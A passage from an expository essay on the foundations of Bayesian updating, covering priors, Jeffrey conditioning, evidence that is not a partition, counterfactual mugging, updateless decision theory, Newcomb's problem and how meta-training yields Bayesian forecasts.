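Kuzmics's result also depends on choosing the whole rule in advance. Suppose a minimax chooser considers the worst case only after the first toss lands heads, and still treats both biases as possible. Either guess might be wrong, so each has a worst-case loss of 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin reduces the worst-case expected loss to 1/2. Doing this after every observation gives expected losses of (0.5, 0.5), and following the toss dominates that rule. The minimax chooser therefore behaves like a Bayesian only if they stick to the plan they made in advance, and time-slice theorists deny that they have to stick to it.

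### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, an online essay from April 2026, objects that the complete class theorem starts with an agent who already has a utility function. Its own theorem starts from two conditions on behaviour. The first, *consequentialism*, is that an agent's choice depends only on the ordered list of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) on offer. The second, *reflective stability*, applies to a leader who must appoint a successor before knowing which of several decisions the successor will face. If some candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every one of those decisions, the leader must appoint a successor who gives the same overall lottery as that candidate would.

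The key step is a proof that a stable leader can't turn down a change in one decision and the opposite change in another. Suppose the leader chooses lottery L over L + d in one decision and M over M − d in a second, and the successor is equally likely to face either decision. A faithful candidate, listed first, offers the average of L and M. A rival who would choose M − d in the second decision offers the average of L and M − d. Now replace the second decision with one in which every act leads to M − d, and list first a rival who would choose L + d in the first decision. That rival offers the average of L + d and M − d, which equals the average of L and M. The faithful candidate, now listed second, offers the average of L and M − d. The two lists are identical, so a leader who sees only the lists can't pick the first entry from one and the second from the other, as stability requires.

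The changes a stable leader turns down therefore never include both a change and its opposite. The essay shows that these changes also form a convex set, so a plane separates them from their opposites, and the direction perpendicular to the plane assigns a utility to each outcome. Further planes settle any ties. By the theorem, among agents who are consequentialists in the essay's sense, the stable ones are exactly those who maximise expected utility and break ties in this way.

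The proof works, but it derives utilities, not a prior. The agent is given the probabilities in every lottery and the probability of each decision the successor might face, so the theorem doesn't determine what anyone should believe after seeing a coin land heads. The result also depends on the leader seeing only the lotteries. A leader who could tell which candidate was the faithful one could appoint it every time and so preserve any pattern of behaviour, including always picking the option with an expected value closest to 12. The essay suggests that a similar structure may apply to thinking, since choosing a plan resembles choosing who will act on it, but concedes that real agents have to work out their lotteries for themselves.

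## What the derivations assume about priors and evidence

The arguments from plans, bets and accuracy all start from a prior, and the complete class theorem recovers one from behaviour. None of them determines which prior an agent should have. They also assume that evidence arrives in a convenient form and that the agent can do the calculations.

### A prior that never learns

Eve is about to watch 101 tosses of a coin, and she gives every possible sequence the same probability. The first 100 tosses all land heads. After she conditionalizes, two equally probable sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, so her credence in another head is 1/2. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, uses this case to explain why someone might want to break Bayes' rule. But Eve meets the standards of every derivation. Her plan has the highest expected utility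 and accuracy by her own prior, and no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her. The first 100 tosses don't change her credence about the next one because her prior treats the tosses as independent.

The result of spreading probability evenly to avoid prejudice depends on what we spread it over. If Eve had spread hers evenly over the coin's possible biases, from 0 to 1, the 100 heads would have raised her credence in another head to 101/102. Schwarz discusses a similar puzzle, due to van Fraassen, about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The probability that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 cm is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over lengths, but 1/8 if we spread it over volumes. Schwarz argues that a rational prior has to favour some possibilities over others, such as those in which observed patterns continue. That may well be right, but it needs a separate argument.

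Ada can learn only about the patterns her prior includes. Suppose her coin strictly alternates, starting with heads. She gives heads a probability of 0.5 after an even number of tosses and 0.68 after an odd number, when the next toss is always tails. Her log loss averages 1.32 bits per toss, worse than the 1 bit she would get by always giving heads 0.5. If she had given strict alternation a prior probability of 0.001, ten alternating tosses would have raised that probability to about 0.83.

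### Evidence short of certainty

Now suppose Ada glimpses the first toss in poor light and comes away 80% confident that it landed heads. She hasn't become certain of either result, so she can't conditionalize on one. In 1965 Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. It takes the new credences q₁, …, qₙ in the members of a partition as given, and leaves the credences conditional on each member unchanged:

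P_new(A) = Σᵢ qᵢ × P_old(A | Eᵢ).

Ada's credence in a second head becomes 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608. If she were certain of a first head, the rule would give 0.68, as conditionalization does.

Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine whether 80% was a reasonable response to the glimpse. Schwarz's example is someone who looks at tea leaves and comes to believe that the stock market will collapse. The rule would adjust the rest of their opinions to fit that belief, however silly it was to form it.

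Some accuracy arguments fail to support the rule at all. Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed that Ada should adopt whichever credences have the lowest expected penalty by her prior, among those that give a first head 0.8. With the Brier score, this leads somewhere else:

| Credences | HH | HT | TH | TT | Second head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.544 | 0.256 | 0.064 | 0.136 | 0.608 |
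| Lowest expected Brier penalty | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The Brier score favours adding 0.15 to both outcomes that begin with a head and taking 0.15 from both that begin with a tail. Ada would become much more confident of a first head without changing her forecast of the second toss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben Levinstein took this kind of result as a reason to reject the Brier score. But Pettigrew later proved that no additive strictly proper score leads to Jeffrey's rule by this method. (An additive score penalises the credence in each proposition separately and sums the penalties.) The negative logarithm of the credence in the actual outcome does lead to Jeffrey's rule, but the theorem doesn't cover that score because it depends on a single credence.

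Jason Konek instead has Ada point to her experience after the glimpse and think "I had that", a proposition she couldn't have entertained beforehand. If she judges the experience four times as likely after a head as after a tail, conditioning on that proposition gives her a probability of 0.8 for a first head and 0.608 for a second head. These match Jeffrey's numbers, but she has to work out part of her prior after the evidence arrives, so she couldn't have planned the update in advance.

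Skyrms has a betting argument for Jeffrey's rule. Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the argument has two stages, in which the agent first shifts their credences and later learns which member of the partition is true. To apply the argument to Ada's glimpse alone, we also have to assume that a rule open to exploitation over two stages is irrational even when the second stage never happens.

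### Evidence that overlaps

The proofs also assume that the agent will learn exactly one member of a known partition, and that what they learn will be true. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, each equally likely, and you guess cup 2. Bonnie, who knows where the ball is, lifts one of the other two cups and shows you it is empty, choosing at random if both are empty. You will learn either that the ball isn't under cup 1 or that it isn't under cup 3. Both are true if the ball is under cup 2, so the possible pieces of evidence overlap and don't form a partition.

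Conditionalizing on either "not under cup 1" or "not under cup 3" raises your credence in cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. But Bonnie can always find an empty cup to lift, so your guess is still right only a third of the time.

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves that the best plan is to condition on having learned E rather than on E itself. The proof takes the sum that Greaves and Wallace used and groups the states by what you would learn in them, because your credences depend on what you learn. These groups always form a partition. Minimizing the expected penalty within the group where you learn E gives the prior conditional on having learned E. The two rules agree when E is true in exactly the states where you learn it.

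In the cup example, you learn "not under cup 1" whenever the ball is under cup 3 and half the time when it is under cup 2. Conditioning on having learned this gives cup 2 a credence of (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3 and cup 3 a credence of 2/3. The expected Brier penalty, summed over all three cups, is 0.44 for this plan, compared with 0.5 for conditionalizing on the evidence itself.

You could reply that you also saw which cup Bonnie lifted, and including that in your evidence restores the partition. Schoenfield doubts that this works in general. Someone who turns on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also be raining there without their learning it. Redescribing the evidence as "the radio is reporting rain" leaves the same problem, because they might hear only static while the report goes out. Redescribing it as a fact about their experience helps only if they are sure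 to notice every such fact and could never learn anything else directly.

Schoenfield's result also covers false evidence. Suppose Ada will become certain of whatever she thinks she saw, but is wrong one time in five. If she seems to see a head, her best plan is to assign a probability of only 0.8 to the first toss having landed heads. Her probability of heads on the second toss is then 0.608, the same as under Jeffrey's rule.

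### Plans an agent can carry out

Schoenfield's rule requires people to be certain of what they have learned, which may be too much to ask. In an example from Timothy Williamson, you look at a distant clock with no markings. If the time is 4:05, you learn from a glance that it is between 4:04 and 4:06, and if it is 4:06, you learn that it is between 4:05 and 4:07. Because you learn something different at each time, conditioning on having learned "between 4:04 and 4:06" would make you certain that it is exactly 4:05, even though you couldn't see the hand clearly enough to tell.

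Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, objects that such plans aren't available to people whose evidence leaves open what their evidence is. Gallow instead looks for the most accurate of the available plans, which agrees with conditionalization whenever people can tell what they have learned. In reply to a similar proposal, Schoenfield says that the theory concerns ideal processors of information, and that attaching "I learned that" to a proposition is just another way of processing it. That reply is hard to apply to the clock example, because processing information can't make a blurred view of the clock clearer.

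Schultheis (2025), in *Accurate Updating*, adds that Schoenfield's theorem compares the results of following rules, whereas people can only adopt a rule and try to follow it. Someone who misjudges their evidence will condition on the wrong thing. But Schultheis proves that people who are confident enough that they will identify their evidence correctly should still expect to do better with a close variant of Schoenfield's rule than with conditionalization. Under this variant, they condition on having that evidence and having identified it correctly.

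Going back to plain conditionalization has a problem too, as Gallow shows with an example from Bernhard Salow. You want to believe that you are popular, and your credence that you are is 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to put the ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then shows you an empty cup, either cup 1 or cup 3. If your evidence is only that that cup is empty, conditionalizing raises your credence to 1/2, whether or not you are popular. Repeating the procedure raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

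A bookmaker can exploit the same flaw. Before Bonnie lifts a cup, you would sell the bookmaker a ticket for 30 pence that pays 90 pence if the ball is under cup 2. After she lifts it, you would buy the ticket back for 45 pence, losing 15 pence wherever the ball is.

Gallow argues that this undermines Lewis's betting argument even where the evidence forms a partition. Suppose an object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, each with probability 1/3. Kim will learn its colour, Lee will learn its shape, and Max will learn either that it is green or that it is a sphere. To avoid a sure loss, Kim must conditionalize after learning that the object is green, and Lee after learning that it is a sphere. If the right response depends only on the prior and the evidence, Max must respond to "green" as Kim does and to "sphere" as Lee does. Max's credence in a green sphere then rises to 1/2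 either way, which exposes Max to a sure loss. So anyone who thinks cases like Max's are possible must accept either that the right response depends on what else one might have learned or that a rational agent can face a sure loss.

### Surprises and new hypotheses

Conditionalization does not determine how to respond to evidence with prior probability zero. Maximizing expected value does not determine this either, because the response to such evidence adds nothing to a plan's expected value, so every response ties for best. Nielsen's repair determines only the credence in the evidence itself.

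A hypothesis with prior probability zero causes a different problem, because conditionalization can never raise that probability. Ada assigns zero probability to the coin being fair. A fair coin has nearly a one in five chance of landing heads at least 55 times in 100 tosses, and exactly 55 heads would lead her to favour the 0.8 coin by more than a million to one.

An agent could try to include in her prior every pattern she might come to suspect. Weinstein compares this to making a chess player settle on a complete strategy before the first move, and notes that a prior covering every computable pattern can't be computed. The alternative is to start with a simple model and abandon it if it fails badly. Abandoning it breaks Bayes' rule, but Weinstein proves that the resulting sure loss can't exceed the prior probability of ever abandoning the model multiplied by the most she could lose on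 bets made afterwards. If that probability is 5% and she could lose at most $100 on those bets, the limit is $5.

In the proof, every bet's expected value is calculated from the original prior. Bets made before the agent abandons the model have an expected value of at least zero, since the agent accepted them while still conditionalizing. Later bets occur only in the 5% of cases where the agent abandons the model, and they lose at most $100. The expected total loss is therefore at most $5, and a guaranteed loss can't be larger than the expected loss.

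The 5% has to cover every way Eve might abandon her model. Under her prior, every sequence of eleven tosses is equally improbable, so if she chose her test after seeing the results, she could always find an excuse to abandon the model. Weinstein's solution is to set the test in advance. After six alternating tosses, Eve might decide to give up her model if the next five also alternate. Under her prior, the probability of this is 1/32, or about 3.1%, which leaves 1.9% for testing any later suspicions.

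A bookmaker can't exploit Eve with bets that settle on the next toss, because multiplying her successive forecasts along each sequence gives a single prior that would have produced the same forecasts by conditionalization. The bookmaker can exploit her only if, before she abandons her model, she makes a bet that depends on what happens afterwards. A rare change of model therefore need not make her much less consistent, though this doesn't establish which model she should adopt next or whether it will be more accurate.

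### Agents that cannot do the calculation

The laws of probability require certainty in every logical truth, which is called *logical omniscience*. Someone who has credence 1/2 that the millionth digit of π is odd violates these laws, because the digit is the same in every possible state. Yet 1/2 seems sensible for someone who hasn't worked out the digit. The derivations don't determine what credence that person should have, because their states can't represent uncertainty about mathematics.

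Even an agent with no such doubts may be unable to compute its posterior. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 tosses. Ada can compute hers from a tally of heads and tails only because her prior has a simple structure.

Such an agent can still use the prior to compare the procedures it can carry out, but the best of them may not be conditionalization. The sum over evidence splits only if the agent can choose its response to each observation separately. Someone who can't remember the first toss has to make the same forecast after a head as after a tail, and by Ada's prior the best single forecast is Ben's 0.5. The best procedure also depends on the effort of calculating. Watching the first toss is worth 4 pence to Ada when the ticket costs 60 pence, so if the time she spent calculating were worth 5 pence to her, she would do better to refuse the ticket without calculating.

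With the randomly priced £1 ticket, someone who uses a credence q instead of the correct posterior p loses (q − p)²/2 pounds on average, so small errors cost little. Dan, who uses 0.60 instead of 0.68, loses about a third of a penny, and an error of 0.01 costs a two-hundredth of a penny.

An agent that can't compute its posterior is therefore entitled to approximate it, and to stop when further accuracy is worth less than the effort. It often can't calculate exactly when to stop, because that calculation also takes effort. Weinstein's combination of a simple model, a test chosen in advance and a limit on later stakes is useful here because the agent can apply it without knowing its full posterior. Schoenfield warns that a theory of the best rule an agent can execute will be messy and will vary from one agent to another, but that seems acceptable for a theory that real agents could use.

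### Where the hypotheses come from

An agent also needs hypotheses before it can assign them probabilities. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, argues that updating can't explain how the agent gets them. Conditionalization changes the probabilities of a fixed set of events, without adding any event to the set or determining what the events are about. Ada's table includes the possibility that the coin has a bias of 0.8, but conditionalizing would not have given her the idea of a bias.

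Wu mainly examines how people come to judge that one thing causes another. Drawing on David Hume, Wu argues that a full explanation must cover three things besides updating: how people get the idea of causation from experience, how they bring the relevant cases to mind and compare them in the right respect, and what makes them believe a causal claim instead of merely entertaining it.

In one of Wu's examples, two systems learn a hidden rule that either leaves a binary digit alone or flips it. A single observation reveals which. Both systems conditionalize correctly and report the same posterior probability, but only one uses it to answer new questions. The other always repeats the digit it was given, so it fails whenever the rule is to flip.

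A model by Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum is the hardest case for Wu. It starts with a meaningless symbol and learns laws that give the symbol the role of an intervention, an action that changes something from outside. Wu accepts that this is genuine learning, but points out that the model begins with a logical vocabulary and ready-made detectors for perceptual cues. The model also doesn't explain why people experience causes as making their effects happen, an experience Hume traced to a felt habit of expectation.

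Wu is right about conditionalization, though the point follows almost directly from its definition. It does not undermine the derivations, which concern how an agent should revise credences it already has, and Wu accepts that a rule can be justified without explaining where concepts come from. The requirement about experience is best read as a claim about how people judge causes. The device that forecasts Ada's coin from a tally has no idea of causation and no feelings of expectation, but it makes the forecasts that conditionalization requires.

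The requirement about belief matters more for the derivations, which evaluate credences as guides to choice or as opinions about the world. They give no reason to use Bayes' rule to update a number that a system stores but neither acts on nor treats as its opinion.

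## What the derivations assume about acts and their payoffs

The derivation from advance plans requires payoffs to be separable across evidence, as they are with Ada's ticket, but some problems don't meet this condition. In those problems, an agent can update correctly, pick the best act by its new credences, and still depart from the plan that was best by its prior.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case comes from an online essay, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin, which lands heads, and asks Ada for $100. It says it would have given her $10,000 if the coin had landed tails and it had predicted that she would pay on heads. (In Nesov's original, the request comes on tails.) Ada had never heard of the game before the toss and will never play it again.

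| Policy | Contribution of heads | Contribution of tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$50 | +$5,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950. Once Ada knows the coin landed heads, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. This conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability r about both payers and refusers, paying is the better policy whenever r is above 50.5%.

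The derivation began by writing the payoff in a state s as u(f(Eᵢ), s), where f(Eᵢ) is the act that the plan prescribes for the evidence received in that state. In Nesov's game, the payoff on tails depends on what the plan prescribes for heads, so we have to write u(f, s), with the whole plan inside:

EU(f) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) × [ Σ(s in Eᵢ) P(s | Eᵢ) × u(f, s) ].

We can still group the states by evidence, and the conditional probabilities are still correct. But the next step fails because it requires each bracket to contain only one of the plan's choices, and Ada's choice on heads now appears in both. If she maximises the heads bracket alone, she saves $50 there and loses $5,000 in the other.

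This doesn't refute the theorems about preference. Ghirardato's result, for instance, relies on dynamic consistency, whose formal version compares only acts with the same outcomes whenever E is false. Paying and refusing have different outcomes on tails, so the condition doesn't apply to them. Ada can satisfy all the axioms, become certain of heads, and prefer keeping $100 to losing it. But no available policy both keeps the $100 on heads and collects the $10,000 on tails. The theorems still determine what she should believe, but they no longer guarantee that acting on those beliefs carries out the best plan.

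Separability can also fail without a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then forms a credence that it is high. Suppose she loses the square of his credence, in pounds. When she draws a low card, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows her low cards, he will be certain that a hidden card is high, and she will lose £1 whenever she draws a high card. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 pence on average. If she never shows a card, Bob's credence stays at 1/2 and she loses only 25 pence.

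A plan can even change which evidence arrives, so P(Eᵢ) can depend on the plan, whereas the derivation treats it as fixed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a blackmailer who can predict whether a victim would pay after the release of a computer virus. Suppose that the virus would do $1,000 of damage, that paying $300 would prevent it, and that the blackmailer attacks only people who would pay. A victim who finds the virus on their system loses less by paying than by refusing. But people whose policy is to pay lose $300, while those whose policy is to refuse lose nothing because they are never attacked.

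### Choosing a policy without updating

One response is updateless choice, in which the agent follows the policy that is best under the prior instead of choosing by the posterior. Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind in an online essay, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats the agent as a program that larger programs call, each describing a possible world. Given an input, the agent looks for the output with the best results across all of these worlds, including those where that input never occurs. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor's calculation on tails depends on what the agent does on heads. Paying on heads improves the outcome on tails, so the agent pays.

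Dai returned to the subject that November in "Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?", and the earlier essay already suggests an answer to both halves of that title. If a world never gives the agent this input, and nothing in it depends on what the agent does with the input, then that world contributes the same amount to every option. The agent can leave it out of the comparison without setting its probability to zero and rescaling the rest. On this account, updating is a shortcut that gives the right choice when the excluded worlds don't depend on the present act, and a mistake when they do.

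An urn with five red and five white balls illustrates the favourable case. Someone draws all ten balls without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. The agent tries to get the best average logarithmic score. Dai has the agent search for the best function from past draws to forecasts, with no updating step. The best function forecasts the fraction of the remaining balls that are red: 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. Conditionalization gives the same forecasts. There are 252 equally probable orders of colours, and the total logarithmic loss is log₂ 252, or about 7.98 bits, for every order.

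The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a flaw in Dai's first version, which used the prior to choose each act separately instead of choosing a whole policy. In the example, the agent sees a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If the agent is more than two-thirds confident that it would have taken $10 in the other case, taking $10 now has the higher expected payoff. Dai's revised version compares complete policies and chooses the best one, "always $20".

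### Whether to pay after seeing heads

Nesov's readers argued that if you want to be the kind of person who pays when asked, you had better pay when someone asks. Ada can agree that it would have been good to be that kind of person and still ask why she should pay now. Nesov deliberately gives her no chance to commit beforehand.

DiGiovanni, whose time-slice view treats earlier and later selves as separate decision-makers, discusses a related problem. A driver who can predict your behaviour will rescue you from a desert only if you will pay once you reach the city. By then, paying can no longer affect the rescue. DiGiovanni compares your later self to your mother, who cares about your survival as much as you do. If the driver, who is frail and harmless, met her in the city and demanded that she burn $5, the fact that you were rescued would give her no reason to do it.

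DiGiovanni objects to updateless choice in general because it relies on a perspective the later self no longer holds, and that objection applies here too. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from, since it can't be Ada's present credence in heads, which is 1.

Suppose instead that the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if Ada would also have paid on the other side. Payers now finish $9,900 ahead however the coin lands and refusers gain nothing, so the argument for paying needs no prior over the coin. But this version doesn't isolate the question of updating, because Ada could update and still pay. Even if she is certain of heads, she doesn't yet know whether she will get the $10,000, and her paying now would be good evidence that she would have paid on tails too. In Nesov's version,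 she already knows that she won't get the prize.

The case for paying is strongest as advice about what sort of agent to build or become before the coin lands, and the case for refusing as advice to an agent that has seen the result and can still choose freely. The plan-based derivation can't settle which advice to follow, because it was supposed to show that the two pieces of advice agree.

### Why an updateless agent may not learn

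Whether paying is the better policy depends heavily on the prior. One of Nesov's readers imagined another predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the original request. If Ada's prior gives probability p to meeting this other predictor and 1 − p to playing Nesov's game, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. If Ada then meets the original predictor, ordinary updating would make the other one irrelevant, but an updateless agent would still weigh it by its prior probability when choosing a policy.

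*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, by Demski, develops this into an objection to updateless choice. Suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to living among lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such requests. An updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay if the lizards' reward is above $4,950, even if it has overwhelming evidence that it is on Earth. If the prior gives the lizards a probability of only one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion has the same effect. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and a broad prior is likely to include strange worlds like this one.

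Demski gives another example in which the predictor comes back every week, always referring to the same coin toss. If the coin had landed tails, Ada would have received $10,000 in every week for which the predictor expected her to pay. Judged by her prior, each payment is as good a deal as the one before, so an updateless Ada pays forever. After 100 weeks she has given away $10,000 for the sake of a result she knows didn't happen.

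As a possible remedy, Demski formulates a condition called *Eventual Learning*. At each time, the agent chooses updatelessly, but from a prior that includes everything it observed up to some earlier time. That earlier time must keep advancing without limit. With a lag of one year, for example, Ada would pay the weekly predictor for a year and then stop, because her working prior would by then include the result of the toss. She could still pay a predictor who asked about a new coin.

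A critic can reply that stopping after a year is a mistake according to the original prior, so Ada would want to modify herself to keep paying. Demski answers that this objection relies too heavily on the original prior. Decision problems usually come with a prior that describes them correctly, whereas an agent in the world has to discover which problem it faces. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and leaves open whether some rich prior would let a fully updateless agent learn without it. But the examples show that following the best policy according to your prior is a poor rule if that prior is a rough first guess.

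*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* points out that Dai's theory also leaves the agent's early opinions about logic unchanged, so an agent that was once wrong about a calculation might follow a bad strategy forever. The essay favours an agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose policies for the future. This agent would do well in the problems it anticipated, but it would have no reason to honour a deal it first heard about after the coin had landed.

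### The absent-minded driver

Ada can also defend paying while still updating. Suppose the predictor works by simulating her in such detail that when she hears the request, she can't tell whether she is the real Ada on heads or the simulated one on tails. If she gives each possibility 1/2, the expected value of paying is again 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. This defense works only if she cares what the real Ada receives and if she could be a simulation. It also uses a *self-locating* credence, which is about where or when one is and not only about what the world is like. The derivations so far have not included such credences.

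The standard example is Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's puzzle of the absent-minded driver. In the version that *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) reproduces, a driver can leave the road at either of two junctions. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The junctions look the same, and the driver won't remember passing the first when he reaches the second.

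A driver who always leaves gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. But the driver can also randomise. Continuing with probability p at each junction has an expected value of

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. As *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes, when an agent can face the same choice twice without knowing it, the best strategy may require randomising. With milder forms of forgetting, some strategy without randomisation is always among the best.

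Now the driver reaches a junction. Conditionalizing on "I am at a junction" changes nothing, because that happens on every trip. To get a credence about which junction it is, the driver has to reason differently. Someone who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so it seems natural to give the first a credence of 3/5. The driver might then reconsider p, using these credences as weights:

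3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, so the driver now wants to halve the chance of continuing, despite having learned nothing unexpected. By the advance calculation, that policy is worth only 1. If the driver keeps revising the credences and the policy until they are consistent with each other, p settles at 4/9, which is worth about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

The mistake is to vary p at both junctions while holding the credence of 3/5 fixed, even though that credence depends on p. A state in Savage's theory is supposed to be independent of the agent's acts, but "I am at the second junction" depends on them, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first.

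Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry proposed a different calculation, which *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) adopts for a bargaining problem. The driver decides only what to do at the present junction and treats their choice at the other as fixed. With p = 2/3 at the other junction, leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6. The driver is therefore indifferent and has no reason to abandon the best advance policy. Both calculations use the same credence of 3/5, but they differ in what they assume the driver controls.

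### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have the same disagreement about cases in which no one forgets anything. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor that is 99% reliable has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

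*Evidential decision theory* weights each state by its probability given the act:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s).

Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. *Causal decision theory* asks what the act would bring about. Your choice can't change what is in the box, so each state keeps the same weight whatever you do:

U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s).

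If m is your credence that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000m and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever m is.

The derivations use P(s) to calculate the expected utility of every act. This is harmless when the act is no evidence about the state. For example, whether Ada buys her ticket is no evidence about how the coin will land, so V and U are equal. But because the derivations use P(s) for every act, they don't address a disagreement that could arise between two people who watch a thousand earlier players, conditionalize on everything they saw, and agree on every probability, yet make opposite choices.

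Evidential theory needs only probabilities and utilities. Causal theory also needs some counterfactual structure, as the online essay *Coherent Care* (2026) observes. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) reserves the label "purely Bayesian" for evaluating acts by conditioning on them. Evidential theory may therefore seem the natural partner for Bayesian updating, but needing less structure doesn't make it right. P(s | a) measures how strongly an act indicates a state, and a causal theorist thinks that is the wrong basis for choice. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) makes the counterfactual structure explicit by giving the agent a subjective model of what its own utility would be under each act.

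The choice between causal and evidential decision theory also affects betting arguments. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fair coin determines whether Beauty wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), with no memory of any earlier waking. Philosophers dispute whether her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2 or 1/3. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2017) describes a game in which she gets 5 for choosing Left if the coin landed heads, and 2 each time she chooses Right if it landed tails. In advance, always choosing Left has an expected payoff of 2.5 and always choosing Right has one of 2, so the better plan is Left. If her credence in heads on waking is 1/3, Left is worth 5/3 and Right 4/3 under causal theory, so she follows the plan. Under evidential theory, her choice is evidence that she chooses the same way at both wakings, so Right is worth 2/3 × 4 = 8/3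 and she departs from the plan. The paper also gives a game in which evidential theory goes wrong with a credence of 1/2. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2017) recounts that a well-known betting argument against the credence of 1/2 succeeds if Beauty is a causal decision theorist but fails if she is an evidential one. A sure loss in such cases may come from the credence, the decision theory or the combination.

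Even the value of an advance plan can depend on the choice between these theories. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging scans Ada's brain before tossing the coin, and between the scan and the toss she can commit to paying. As *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, an evidential theorist would normally commit, because doing so is evidence that the scan showed a payer. A causal theorist would refuse, since nothing she does now can change the scan. By her calculation, committing to pay loses $50 on average, and the $4,950 figure applies only to a commitment made before the scan.

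Good's theorem that free information never hurts also fails for an evidential theorist. With the opaque box closed, she takes it alone and expects $990,000. If she could look inside first, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, because two boxes would then be worth $1,000 more than one. A predictor who foresaw this would usually leave the opaque box empty, so she would expect only $11,000 and would pay a lot not to look. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that looking first is rational only when it is a way to make your act depend on what you learn, and looking does not do that here.

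An updateless agent takes one box even after seeing the million. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that people who do this usually leave richer than people who take both boxes. He denies that this makes their choice rational, because anyone who can see both boxes is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both.

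## Why training and selection can favour Bayesian behaviour

The derivations give an agent reasons to conditionalize, whereas training only adjusts the numerical settings of a system, usually a neural network, to lower its average loss over many examples. But if the examples come from varied sources, the forecasts with the lowest average loss are the ones a Bayesian would make. This can be proved with only one change to the accuracy theorem.

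### The forecast with the lowest training loss

*Meta-training* means training one system with memory on many tasks drawn from a distribution, so that it must work out each new task from its observations. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the designer clears the network's memory, draws a task at random, generates a sequence of observations from that task, and adjusts the network's weights (its numerical settings) to reduce the log loss of its forecasts. With Ada's coin, the designer picks the 0.8 coin or the 0.2 coin with equal probability before each sequence. The network forecasts each toss from the earlier ones, without being told which coin is in use.

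In 1,000 such sequences, about 500 begin with a head, 400 of them from the 0.8 coin and 100 from the 0.2 coin. A second head follows in about 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100, or 340 of the 500. If the network assigns probability q to a second head after a first, its total loss on those forecasts is −340 log q − 160 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.68. This matches Ada's forecast, although the loss is calculated only from the network's forecasts and the tosses.

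The general proof has the same form. Let ξ be the probability that the designer's procedure produces a given sequence, averaged over tasks, and let π be the network's forecasts. The expected loss on the next observation x, over all histories h of a given length, is

Σₕ ξ(h) × [ −Σₓ ξ(x | h) log π(x | h) ].

As in the accuracy theorem, each bracket contains one forecast only, and by strict propriety it is lowest exactly when π(x | h) equals ξ(x | h). If τ stands for the task,

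ξ(x | h) = Σ P(τ | h) × P(x | τ, h), summed over tasks τ.

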